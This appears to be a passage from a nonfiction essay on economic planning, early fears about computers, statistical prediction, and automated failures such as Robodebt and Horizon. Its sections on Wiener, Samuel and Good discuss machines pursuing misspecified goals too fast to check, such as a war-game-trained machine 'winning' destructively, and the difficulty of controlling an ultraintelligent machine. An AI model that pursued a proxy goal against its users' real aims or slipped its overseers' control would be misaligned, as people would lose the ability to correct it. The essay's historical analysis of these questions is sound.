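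Others thought the calculation was manageable. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, had shown that a computer can quickly add up the inputs that a list of outputs requires. Shalizi (2012) replied in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, that someone must first have decided how much of everything to make and which method to use for each product, which is most of the problem. He also wrote that the obstacle was one of scale, not principle. By his figures, a computer a thousand times faster would finish the plan in a year, so the calculation may become feasible. But his estimate is optimistic in one way, because it assumes that costs rise in proportion to output. A flight to Novosibirsk, for example, has a minimum cost however few people are on it, and no general method solves large problems of that kind quickly.

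Better computers would not answer his other objections. Managers lie to planners about what their factories can do, and there is no good mathematical remedy. Somebody must also decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and likewise for millions of other goods. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies to every towel, but then somebody has to choose the proportions. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involves choosing between people's needs.

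Current AI may change what data is available more than it changes these choices. A language model can read maintenance logs, emails and customer complaints that could not be put into statistics, which weakens Hayek's claim that such knowledge cannot reach central planners. But it cannot read what nobody has recorded, and a manager who gains by understating a factory's capacity can understate it in an email as well as in a statistical return.

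Much planning already goes on inside companies. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon's parable of a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and the market transactions between them as red lines, and would report seeing mostly green. Companies can plan because profit gives them a single goal and the markets around them supply prices. AI may therefore do more to enlarge companies than to revive central planning boards.

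### When prices replaced custom

Mises and Hayek worried about losing markets, but many people in earlier centuries had suffered when markets arrived. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who wrote that medieval society ran "by custom and tradition" and that the market system was "born in agony", in an upheaval that lasted from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth. Local fairs had existed all along, but now people began to buy and sell land and labour. Custom had previously settled who worked which field and what they owed for it.

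Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, gave the best-known account of this change in *The Great Transformation* (1944), a year before Hayek's essay. He argued that nineteenth-century England had tried to let markets govern a whole society. Labour is part of people's lives and land is part of nature, and nobody produces either for sale. Polanyi thought that if a society leaves them entirely to the market, a fall in price can ruin a family or a district.

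One of Polanyi's main cases began in 1795, when magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire decided to top up poor labourers' wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. The Poor Law of 1834 aimed to end such payments to people who could work, leaving them to take whatever wage an employer offered or enter a workhouse. Historians dispute how widely the Berkshire scale applied and whether it caused the harm that Polanyi and others attributed to it. Either way, the magistrates had to find out how many children a man had, which an employer paying the market wage did not need to know.

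Hayek's praise and Polanyi's alarm largely describe the same property. A tin user can respond to a price without knowing who else needs the tin or why, and an employer can do so without knowing who depends on the worker he dismisses. Suppose canners on another continent switch to aluminium. The price of tin falls and a mine cuts its output, as Hayek would want. A miner loses his job and may never learn why. A citizen whom an office treats badly can at least appeal to a higher one, but the miner has nobody to appeal to, because nobody set the price of tin.

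Polanyi also worried about people who had only their wages to live on, and that concern is not about information. A miner with unemployment insurance receives the same signal from the market but suffers much less from it. Governments and workers responded to the market with factory laws, trade unions and social insurance, which Polanyi saw as society protecting itself. These measures left most prices free to change, but they also gave workers less reason to move to where the work was. Shalizi agrees that people confront the market as an alien force, but adds that a bureaucracy or even a democracy can feel just as alien. He suggests using such powers to check one another.

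### What prices leave out

A market can lead people to act on more knowledge than any of them has, as it does with tin. But prices reflect what people want only when they have money to spend on it. If one household will pay 5 for milk for its cat and another can pay only 1 for milk for a child, the cat gets the milk. Shalizi therefore argues that prices would reflect people's needs much better if incomes were more equal. He also thinks that prices give people all the information they need only under absurdly extreme conditions.

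Prices can also go wrong when people buy to resell. Someone who thinks a house is worth 300,000 may still pay 350,000 if they expect to sell it for 400,000. If enough buyers reason like this, the price mostly reflects their guesses about one another, and it may be a worse guide to value than the judgement of a sceptic who stays out of the market. The Nasdaq index of American shares, many of them in technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Investors may have learned something new in that time, so the fall alone does not prove that the earlier prices were wrong, but it is hard to name any news about these companies that would justify so large a loss. Bubbles are a serious reason to distrust the prices of shares and houses, but a weaker reason to distrust the price of a material that factories buy and soon use up.

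The market may have no information to combine about harms that have no price. Mises himself gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. Someone calculating whether it would be profitable can count the tourists it would drive away, but not the beauty that would be lost. Mises saw no great difficulty in this, because people can weigh beauty directly against money. That works if the person deciding cares about the waterfall, but a company that takes the profit while villagers lose the view has no reason to consider their loss.

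Governments can forbid such harms, tax them or limit their total. A 1990 US law capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let their owners trade permits. Owners who could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold their spare permits to others. Officials therefore did not need to know what cuts would cost at each power station, but Congress still had to decide how much pollution to allow.

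## What did people fear from the first computers?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He compared the development of machines to the evolution of species and predicted that machines would come to rule people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), citizens destroy every machine invented in the previous 300 years, according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

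The machines Butler knew supplied power, but by the 1940s engineers were building machines that handled information. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics". His book *Cybernetics*, published in October 1948, was full of difficult mathematics, but Triclot (2010) reports in *La machine à gouverner* that the publishers reprinted it five times in six months. According to Time's *In Man's Image*, the new control mechanisms acted on information more quickly and accurately than people could, never got drunk or tired, and made no mistakes if their designers had done their job.

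### A machine for governing

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Triclot points out that hardly any real computers existed at the time, and France had none.

Dubarle's review, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), began with the speed of the new American machines. One could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. But he thought calculation was only one use for such machines. He expected others to read print aloud to blind people, search the world's libraries, run a postal cheque office and play chess. All of them would gather information and turn it into knowledge or a decision.

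Armies already had devices that predicted where an aircraft would be a few moments later, based on its type, its path so far and the pilot's knowledge that he was being shot at. Dubarle wondered whether a machine could do the same for a whole population. It would combine figures on production and markets with what psychologists knew about the average person, and work out what would probably happen next. Lange's planning board only had to notice shortages and surpluses, but this machine would also predict how people would react to the plan. The state would become the best-informed player in every game, and anyone who refused to cooperate would be ruined without the state having to use force.

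Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon. The amount of information was an obstacle, but he thought it was harder to deal with the way people change their behaviour in response to events, sometimes very quickly. The Gallup poll had just wrongly forecast that President Truman would lose the American election. Dubarle thought predictions about people could be stable only if most people either were unaware of how others were steering them or agreed to leave decisions to a few. He thought the result might be a world state that gave the masses a statistical happiness and was worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. He made the modest practical suggestion that the cybernetics teams recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

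Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers. He feared that some people would use a governing machine to control everyone else. Leaders could also do much the same without a machine, by governing through methods narrow and indifferent enough to have been designed for one. He did not expect a governing machine to take over by itself, because it was far too crude and could not allow for how widely human behaviour varies. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was a prominent engineer who had bought an expensive player piano but cared only about the mechanism, not the music.

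For Wiener, the problem with the governing machine is who owns it, much as it was with the Chicago grain elevators. The machine also makes Weber's problem worse, because a parliament can't question a forecasting machine the way it can question an official, and the people who run the machine may be the only ones able to explain its results.

The comparison with offices was also literal. Triclot quotes Louis Couffignal, who designed early French calculating machines, as writing that such a machine would replace an office of human calculators. Couffignal saw arranging its parts as above all a problem of organising work, which is how de Prony had approached his logarithms.

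### Understanding that comes too late

Ten years later, Wiener (1960) described a different danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. This danger did not require anyone to want power. Few people disputed his starting point, that within a limited range machines work much faster than people and carry out the details more precisely. Machines can therefore outperform people at a task without being more intelligent.

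Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. But that could take years or even generations, while the machine might finish its task in minutes. By the time people understand what it did, their criticism may be useless. He compared them to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work normally but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

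One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is a weak example of the danger of speed, which matters when the damage is done before any reasonable check could reveal it. The owner had six months to notice the unsold bottles. His errors were choosing the wrong goal and not checking the results, and a factory whose workers were paid by the bottle could overproduce in the same way.

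Wiener argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

### The checkers program

Wiener's best evidence that programmers could lose track of their own machines was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A computer cannot try every possible choice in a game of checkers, a number that Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, put at 10⁴⁰. Samuel's program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each option. Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc* that the score might combine the pieces a player had won or lost, how freely the rest could move and how many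 squares they commanded.

Suppose the program counts a piece as 4 points and each available move as 1. Capturing a piece at the cost of three available moves then scores 1, while a move that captures nothing but opens up two more moves scores 2, so the program plays the second. It also records its games and adjusts the points to fit the games it won. If it raises the value of a piece to 6, the capture scores 3 and the program plays that instead. The programmer specified what to count and how to adjust the points, but didn't tell the program to capture more often and may not know what the final values will be.

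Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. They were still clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used the same scoring throughout the game, and that scoring worked less well when few pieces were left.

Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, since humanity would probably be extinct before the machine had enough examples. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for who had won. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a strategy that counted as a win under the rules but destroyed the country.

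Wiener also compared capable machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought a slave could not be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often controlled their less intelligent Roman owners. Weber's view that slaves were indispensable but powerless is safer, because slave economies lasted for centuries and Wiener offered no evidence of how often slaves controlled their owners.

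### Arthur Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine had no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing came out of it that someone had not put in. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from them under the programmer's rules. Anyone who disagreed, he said, had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

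Newspapers also reported the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 in which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. IBM had an interest in saying so because it sold computers, but Samuel, who worked there, had written the program that Wiener was using as evidence.

Samuel was right that he had supplied the checkers program's rules and its definition of winning, but he could not predict its moves, even though they all followed from what he had put in. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic determine whether a hundred-digit number is prime, but someone who knows all the rules may have no idea of the answer. Burck reports that Samuel explained losing to the program by saying that it did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, which is very close to Wiener's starting point.

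Wiener's argument that criticism may come too late requires a machine that acts faster than people can understand it, damage that they can't easily undo, and a goal that differs from what they really want. It doesn't require the machine to have a will. To refute it, Samuel needed to show that programmers could foresee the results of their instructions, or could find out in time to stop the machine. He could stop his checkers program after any move, but stopping a machine that had already launched missiles would not help.

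But Wiener also made the larger claim that as machines became more capable, the domination Butler had predicted came "nearer and nearer". Speed alone cannot justify that claim, because a fast machine with a badly chosen goal can do great harm without any tendency to rule. Samuel's reply is much stronger here.

Neither Wiener nor Samuel changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an early Wiener paper long after Wiener's death, still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused his followers of blaming computers for human failings. But Samuel also noted that computers had been most successful at storing and processing information, which Wiener in 1952 had expected to remain largely beyond them. He suspected that Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen this.

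### Election night, 1952

Many Americans got their first look at a computer on television. On election night in 1952, the CBS network used UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, to forecast the contest between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. The machine was in Philadelphia, and the console viewers saw in the New York studio was a dummy.

Polls had pointed to a close race. UNIVAC's programmers had studied how the count developed in earlier elections so that the computer could project final results from early returns. By about 8:30 p.m., some 3.4 million votes had been counted, roughly 5.5% of the eventual total. UNIVAC forecast 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson, with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of an Eisenhower victory.

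Viewers did not hear this forecast, and accounts differ on whether CBS or the manufacturer, Remington Rand, held it back. It was so far from the polls that the people running the machine did not believe it. They changed the program's assumptions until it gave Eisenhower odds of only 8 to 7, and CBS broadcast that instead. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes to 89. Later that night a Remington Rand spokesman admitted on air that the company should have trusted its machine.

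This was almost the reverse of what Wiener later described. People had time to look at the computer's output and overrule it, and they made it worse by doing so. But their doubts were reasonable, because the method was new and its success was partly luck. The computer predicted that Eisenhower would win 43 states, and he won 39. Yet its prediction of his electoral votes was only four too low, so its errors in different states must have partly cancelled out. It also predicted about 19 million votes for Stevenson, who got more than 27 million. Being able to intervene helps only if people can tell when the machine is wrong, and nobody in Philadelphia or New York could tell that at half past eight.

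### What the public thought

In 1963 the researcher Robert S. Lee surveyed about 3,000 American adults on their attitudes to computers, and in 1970 he published the results as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. The adults responded to statements about what computers could do and how people felt about them, and Lee looked for statements that the same people tended to answer similarly.

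Lee found two groups of statements. One described the computer as a useful tool that speeds up science, helps large companies run efficiently and serves the space programme. The other described it as what he called an "awesome thinking machine", which could think as people do, might decide important questions better than they could, and might one day run their lives. Whether people found computers awesome or frightening was only weakly related to how useful they thought computers were.

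The survey suggests why reassurance like IBM's may not have worked. Someone who already accepts that computers help scientists and accountants can be told so again and remain just as uneasy about a machine that thinks. The survey does not show whether the unease was justified. Most people in 1963 had never used a computer, and their answers may have been based more on films and headlines than on anything a machine had done.

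### The last invention

In *Fortune* in 1964, Burck grouped the fears of the time into three: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to make people feel inferior, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions.

Experts disagreed about the second. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by this in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Marvin Minsky, who studied artificial intelligence at MIT, expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Samuel thought people would stay ahead, because teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine itself would have.

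He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought nobody was likely to build one. Burck supported him with an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a billion billion dollars, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The arithmetic is wrong, because the article's figures of 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each come to $10.5 billion at those prices.

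The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, rejected the idea that the teacher must stay ahead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

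The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion also depends on an assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and each new machine improves on the last by 10 per cent. The scores then grow without limit. But if the first improvement is worth 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the scores never pass 120. Good was certain there would be an explosion and didn't seriously consider that the improvements might keep shrinking in this way.

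Good's condition that the machine be docile is also harder to meet than it looks. Wiener worried about machines no cleverer than their owners, and a slower machine or a better-chosen goal would have addressed much of his concern. Good's machine would understand its own design better than anyone who might check it, so people would have to rely on its advice about how to control it. They would be like Weber's dilettante facing an expert, but with no rival expert to consult. Good had earlier suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines. That might work, but it would also remove the only possible source of a second opinion on the machine's advice.

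### Decisions that computers should not make

Wiener had his own version of Burck's third fear. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger of machines getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed this concern into a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

Weizenbaum had written a program called ELIZA in the mid-1960s. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether they had come because they were unhappy. People confided in it even though it understood nothing. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought similar programs could one day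 treat hundreds of patients an hour.

This shocked Weizenbaum. He argued that people should not hand over certain decisions to computers, even if computers became able to make them. He thought a therapist or a judge must draw on the experience of living a human life to understand another person, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to that experience. When John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what judges knew that people could not tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question was wrong because it assumed that judges contribute only knowledge.

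He also thought that Wiener's problem of late understanding had already arrived. Many programmers had built and patched large programs over years, and by the time the original programmers left, nobody understood how a whole program worked. Organisations kept using these programs because they had come to depend on them, and officials could blame the computer for decisions that people had made. One of his examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Military staff had arranged for Pentagon computers to turn true reports of the raids into false ones, and afterwards the country's most senior officer complained that he had become a slave to computers.

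The weakness of Weizenbaum's argument is the burden it puts on people who need a decision. A patient who cannot afford a therapist is choosing between a program and nothing. Weizenbaum could answer that society should train more therapists instead of offering poor patients an imitation, but this does not help the patient now. His objection to computer judges is easier to defend, since a convicted person may reasonably want to answer to someone who knows what a prison sentence means. But a human judge may also be tired, careless or prejudiced, and some defendants may well prefer the machine.

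## Did formulas and computer records judge better than people?

When Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some decisions away from computers, psychologists had already spent more than twenty years comparing experts' impressions of cases with statistical prediction, which uses a fixed formula fitted to past cases. A clerk could do the calculation on paper. The earliest well-known comparison concerned prisoners released on parole, which means under supervision before the end of their sentences.

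### Counting points for parole

Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and published the results in 1928. He looked at 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, his age and whether he had held a job. According to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), a man got one point for each fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violations. In Burgess's table of 1,000 men, 1.5 per cent of the 68 who scored 16 or more broke their parole, against 76 per cent of the 25 who scored four or less.

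Prison psychiatrists had made their own forecasts. Accounts differ on whether there were two psychiatrists or three, but *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives figures for two. When they expected a man to succeed, the first was right 85 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. When they expected him to fail, the first was right 30 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent. Burgess expected success from anyone with at least ten points, and his forecasts were correct for 86 per cent of the men he expected to succeed and 51 per cent of the rest. The psychiatrists were also undecided about many of the men, while Burgess's points produced a forecast for everyone.

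Burgess's method therefore did at least as well as the better psychiatrist on both counts, but it wasn't very accurate. His table implies that 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so predicting success for every man would have produced 285 mistakes. The ten-point rule produced 278. Lowering the threshold to seven points would have cut the mistakes to 243. Schuessler reports that 22 published tables reduced errors by only 16 per cent on average, compared with predicting the same outcome for everyone. The points were more useful for identifying extremes, since a parole board could release the 68 men with the highest scores with little worry.

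The tables also went out of date. A table that Illinois sociologists drew up in 1938 predicted too many violations among men paroled in the next two years, because violation rates had fallen among men with both high and low scores. Another sociologist, Lloyd Ohlin, found that updating the table every year largely fixed this. He and a colleague also checked a method from 1934, in which a researcher asked several inmates to guess how other prisoners they knew would behave on parole. The guesses were slightly less accurate than Burgess's points, and neither was much better than assuming the average.

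### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected studies like these in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He limited the comparison to cases where the expert had at least the information that went into the formula and only a few outcomes were possible, such as a patient recovering or not. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

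The book covered about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

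*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were close in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap like that between 60 and 50 per cent correct. The experts' training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula used, and they never had less.

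Grove and Meehl argued that when a formula and human judges were about equally accurate, the tie should count for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl had once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as paying a clerk to apply a formula. Counting ties this way is reasonable when people need only a forecast. But almost half of the studies were ties, and a prisoner who would get an equally accurate decision either way may prefer to put his case to a person.

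### Equal weights

Even a crude formula can predict better than an expert. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) examined how well the University of Oregon had chosen its psychology graduate students. He measured success by the ratings their teachers later gave them, and compared prediction methods by correlation, where 0 means no linear relation between prediction and outcome and 1 means a perfect positive one.

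The admissions committee's opinions had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although this figure is based on only 23 students. Dawes then fitted a formula to predict the ratings from an entrance test score, college grades and how selective the college was. When he tested it on students whose data had not been used to fit it, the correlation was 0.38. When he put the three facts on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes thought that fitting them required 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula.

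A dean was unimpressed by correlations of about 0.4 for the formula and 0.2 for the committee. "Twice nothing is nothing," he wrote. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so Dawes answered that 16 per cent was better than 4. He also thought the dean was wrong to assume that anyone could predict the rest. The applicants were bright people of about twenty, and much of what happened to them would depend on luck.

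Dawes concluded that experts were still needed to decide what to look for, but that a formula could often combine their observations better than they could. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

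### Why consistency helps

A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, but a loan officer may rate an application harshly before lunch and generously after it. Suppose a loan officer's ratings would have a correlation of 0.60 with repayment if she weighted every fact correctly and consistently. If each rating also included a random error, unrelated to the applicant, that varied as much as the error-free ratings, the correlation would fall to about 0.42.

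The variance of her ratings doubles, so their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, grows by a factor of the square root of two, about 1.41. The part of the ratings that tracks repayment has not changed, so the correlation falls to 0.60 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.42. The share of variation it accounts for drops by half, from 36 to 18 per cent, even though she understands the applications as well as before. If she rated each application four times with independent errors and took the average, the correlation would recover to about 0.54, but the work would take four times as long.

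The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a way to measure this loss. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from questionnaires whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, then fitted a formula to each psychologist's answers. Each formula used the psychologist's weights but applied them consistently. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. But when students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, formulas fitted to their predictions raised the average correlation from 0.33 to 0.50, a difference almost as large as the loan officer's.

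Recht offers another explanation, that the rules of the contest favour the formula. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 70 of them will repay. Someone who sees only the files does best by predicting that all 100 will repay, which is right 70 times. A formula based on past rates makes this same prediction, so as long as the future resembles the past, an expert with the same data can't beat it on average. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the counsellors, who had interviewed every student, failed to beat a formula that used only two numbers. Either the interviews revealed little about future grades, or the counsellors made poor use of what they learned.

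### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. The formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night at 90 per cent, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

Grove and Meehl thought that few real cases were as clear as the professor's broken leg, where nobody disputes the injury or that it stops him from walking. A parole board that senses remorse in a prisoner may be wrong both about the remorse and about whether remorse keeps people out of prison. They also argued that if an expert does worse than a formula on a set of yes-or-no cases, he must be wrong in more than half of the cases where he overrules it. Suppose he agrees with the formula on 80 of 100 cases. They are right equally often on those 80, so he can only have done worse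 on the other 20.

They admitted a gap in this argument. When experts disagree with a formula, the cause is often carelessness rather than special knowledge, so a few good overrides could be hidden among many bad ones. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two.

The economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li later examined 15 companies that introduced tests for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, in *Discretion in Hiring*. Managers who appeared to override the test's recommendations hired worse employees on average.

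*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared judges with an algorithm that helps them decide whom to release before trial. Nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the comparison required new statistical methods. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

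*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that the judges all worked in one US city, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. But the result suggests that a court shouldn't treat all its judges alike. If it kept records showing whose overrides help, it could give those judges more freedom.

### Diagnosis by language model

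The bail algorithm does much the same job as Burgess's points. Language models can also attempt the open-ended questions that Meehl left to experts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A doctor or a program started with a short description of the patient, asked questions and ordered tests, and then named the disease. Microsoft's system, using a language model from OpenAI, was right about 80 per cent of the time, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent.

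The doctors were generalists and were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they would in a hospital. The journal also picks cases because they are unusual, so the exercises could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with an ordinary cough. Still, the 60-point gap is far larger than any in Goldberg's study, and access to a textbook seems very unlikely to have closed it. The result is good evidence about difficult diagnoses on paper, but much weaker evidence about routine work in a clinic.

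### Following the machine for cover

For decades most experts declined to use formulas. In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used one to select applicants, and all four used it only to draw up a shortlist. A hospital in Ann Arbor had dropped a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer errors. Grove and Meehl suspected that some professionals feared for their jobs. They imagined telling 20 social workers who wrote reports for judges that two of them, with a formula and a supervisor, could do the work of all 20.

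But people also follow machines for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that judges changed their bail decisions when they received a recommendation along with a risk prediction, even though the predictions stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases. Judges probably followed the recommendation because it protected their reputations. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, they could point to the recommendation.

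This may be good if judges were jailing people mainly to avoid blame. But officials can get the same protection from blame when their computer is wrong.

### American rules on credit scores

American lenders began to buy scoring formulas in the late 1950s. They gave applicants points for facts such as time in a job, and refused those whose total was too low. In the 1970s Congress gave applicants ways to challenge the practice but did not ban it.

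The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated the files lenders used to make decisions. A lender who refused someone because of a credit report had to tell them so and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant could find out what was in the file and dispute it, and the company had to investigate and delete anything it could not verify. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, religion, age and other grounds, and entitled rejected applicants to specific reasons. The amendments allowed a scoring system to consider age only if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then it could not count old age against an applicant.

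These rules suited simple formulas well. A lender could check a formula against its record of who had repaid, and could work out which facts had lowered an applicant's score the most. The rules worked less well against wrong data, because people had to notice the errors themselves. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about one in five consumers found an error in a credit report that the company corrected after they disputed it.

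### Robodebt

The Australian government later made people disprove a calculation that it had no good reason to trust. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the whole year. Officials had long compared the two and investigated differences by hand, partly by asking employers for pay records. From 2016 a scheme later known as Robodebt automated most of this work and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If people did not supply payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the system divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

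For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, a total of A$26,000, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

The real benefit rules were complicated, but a simplified version shows how this became a debt. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With earnings of A$1,000, she would lose A$450 and be entitled to only A$50. Over 13 fortnights she would seem to owe A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

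Robodebt's arithmetic was precise, and it gave the right answer for people with steady pay all year. But entitlement depended on when people earned their money, which an annual total doesn't show. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the method was least reliable for the people it was most often used on. The evidence that Meehl and Grove collected doesn't support the method, because they compared formulas with actual outcomes, while Robodebt used its own estimate as the outcome.

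Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The government had used the method against more than 400,000 people by the time it stopped relying on it in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It repaid or cancelled debts of about A$1.8 billion and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and put most of the blame on ministers and officials who had ignored or concealed warnings.

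### Horizon

In Britain, people went to prison because of faulty computer records. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Many paid out of their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them for false accounting.

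A Horizon fault that came to light in 2015 could make cash appear to be missing. A subpostmaster serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not clear, she pressed Enter again several times. Horizon recorded four deliveries totalling £32,000, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000 that it had never received.

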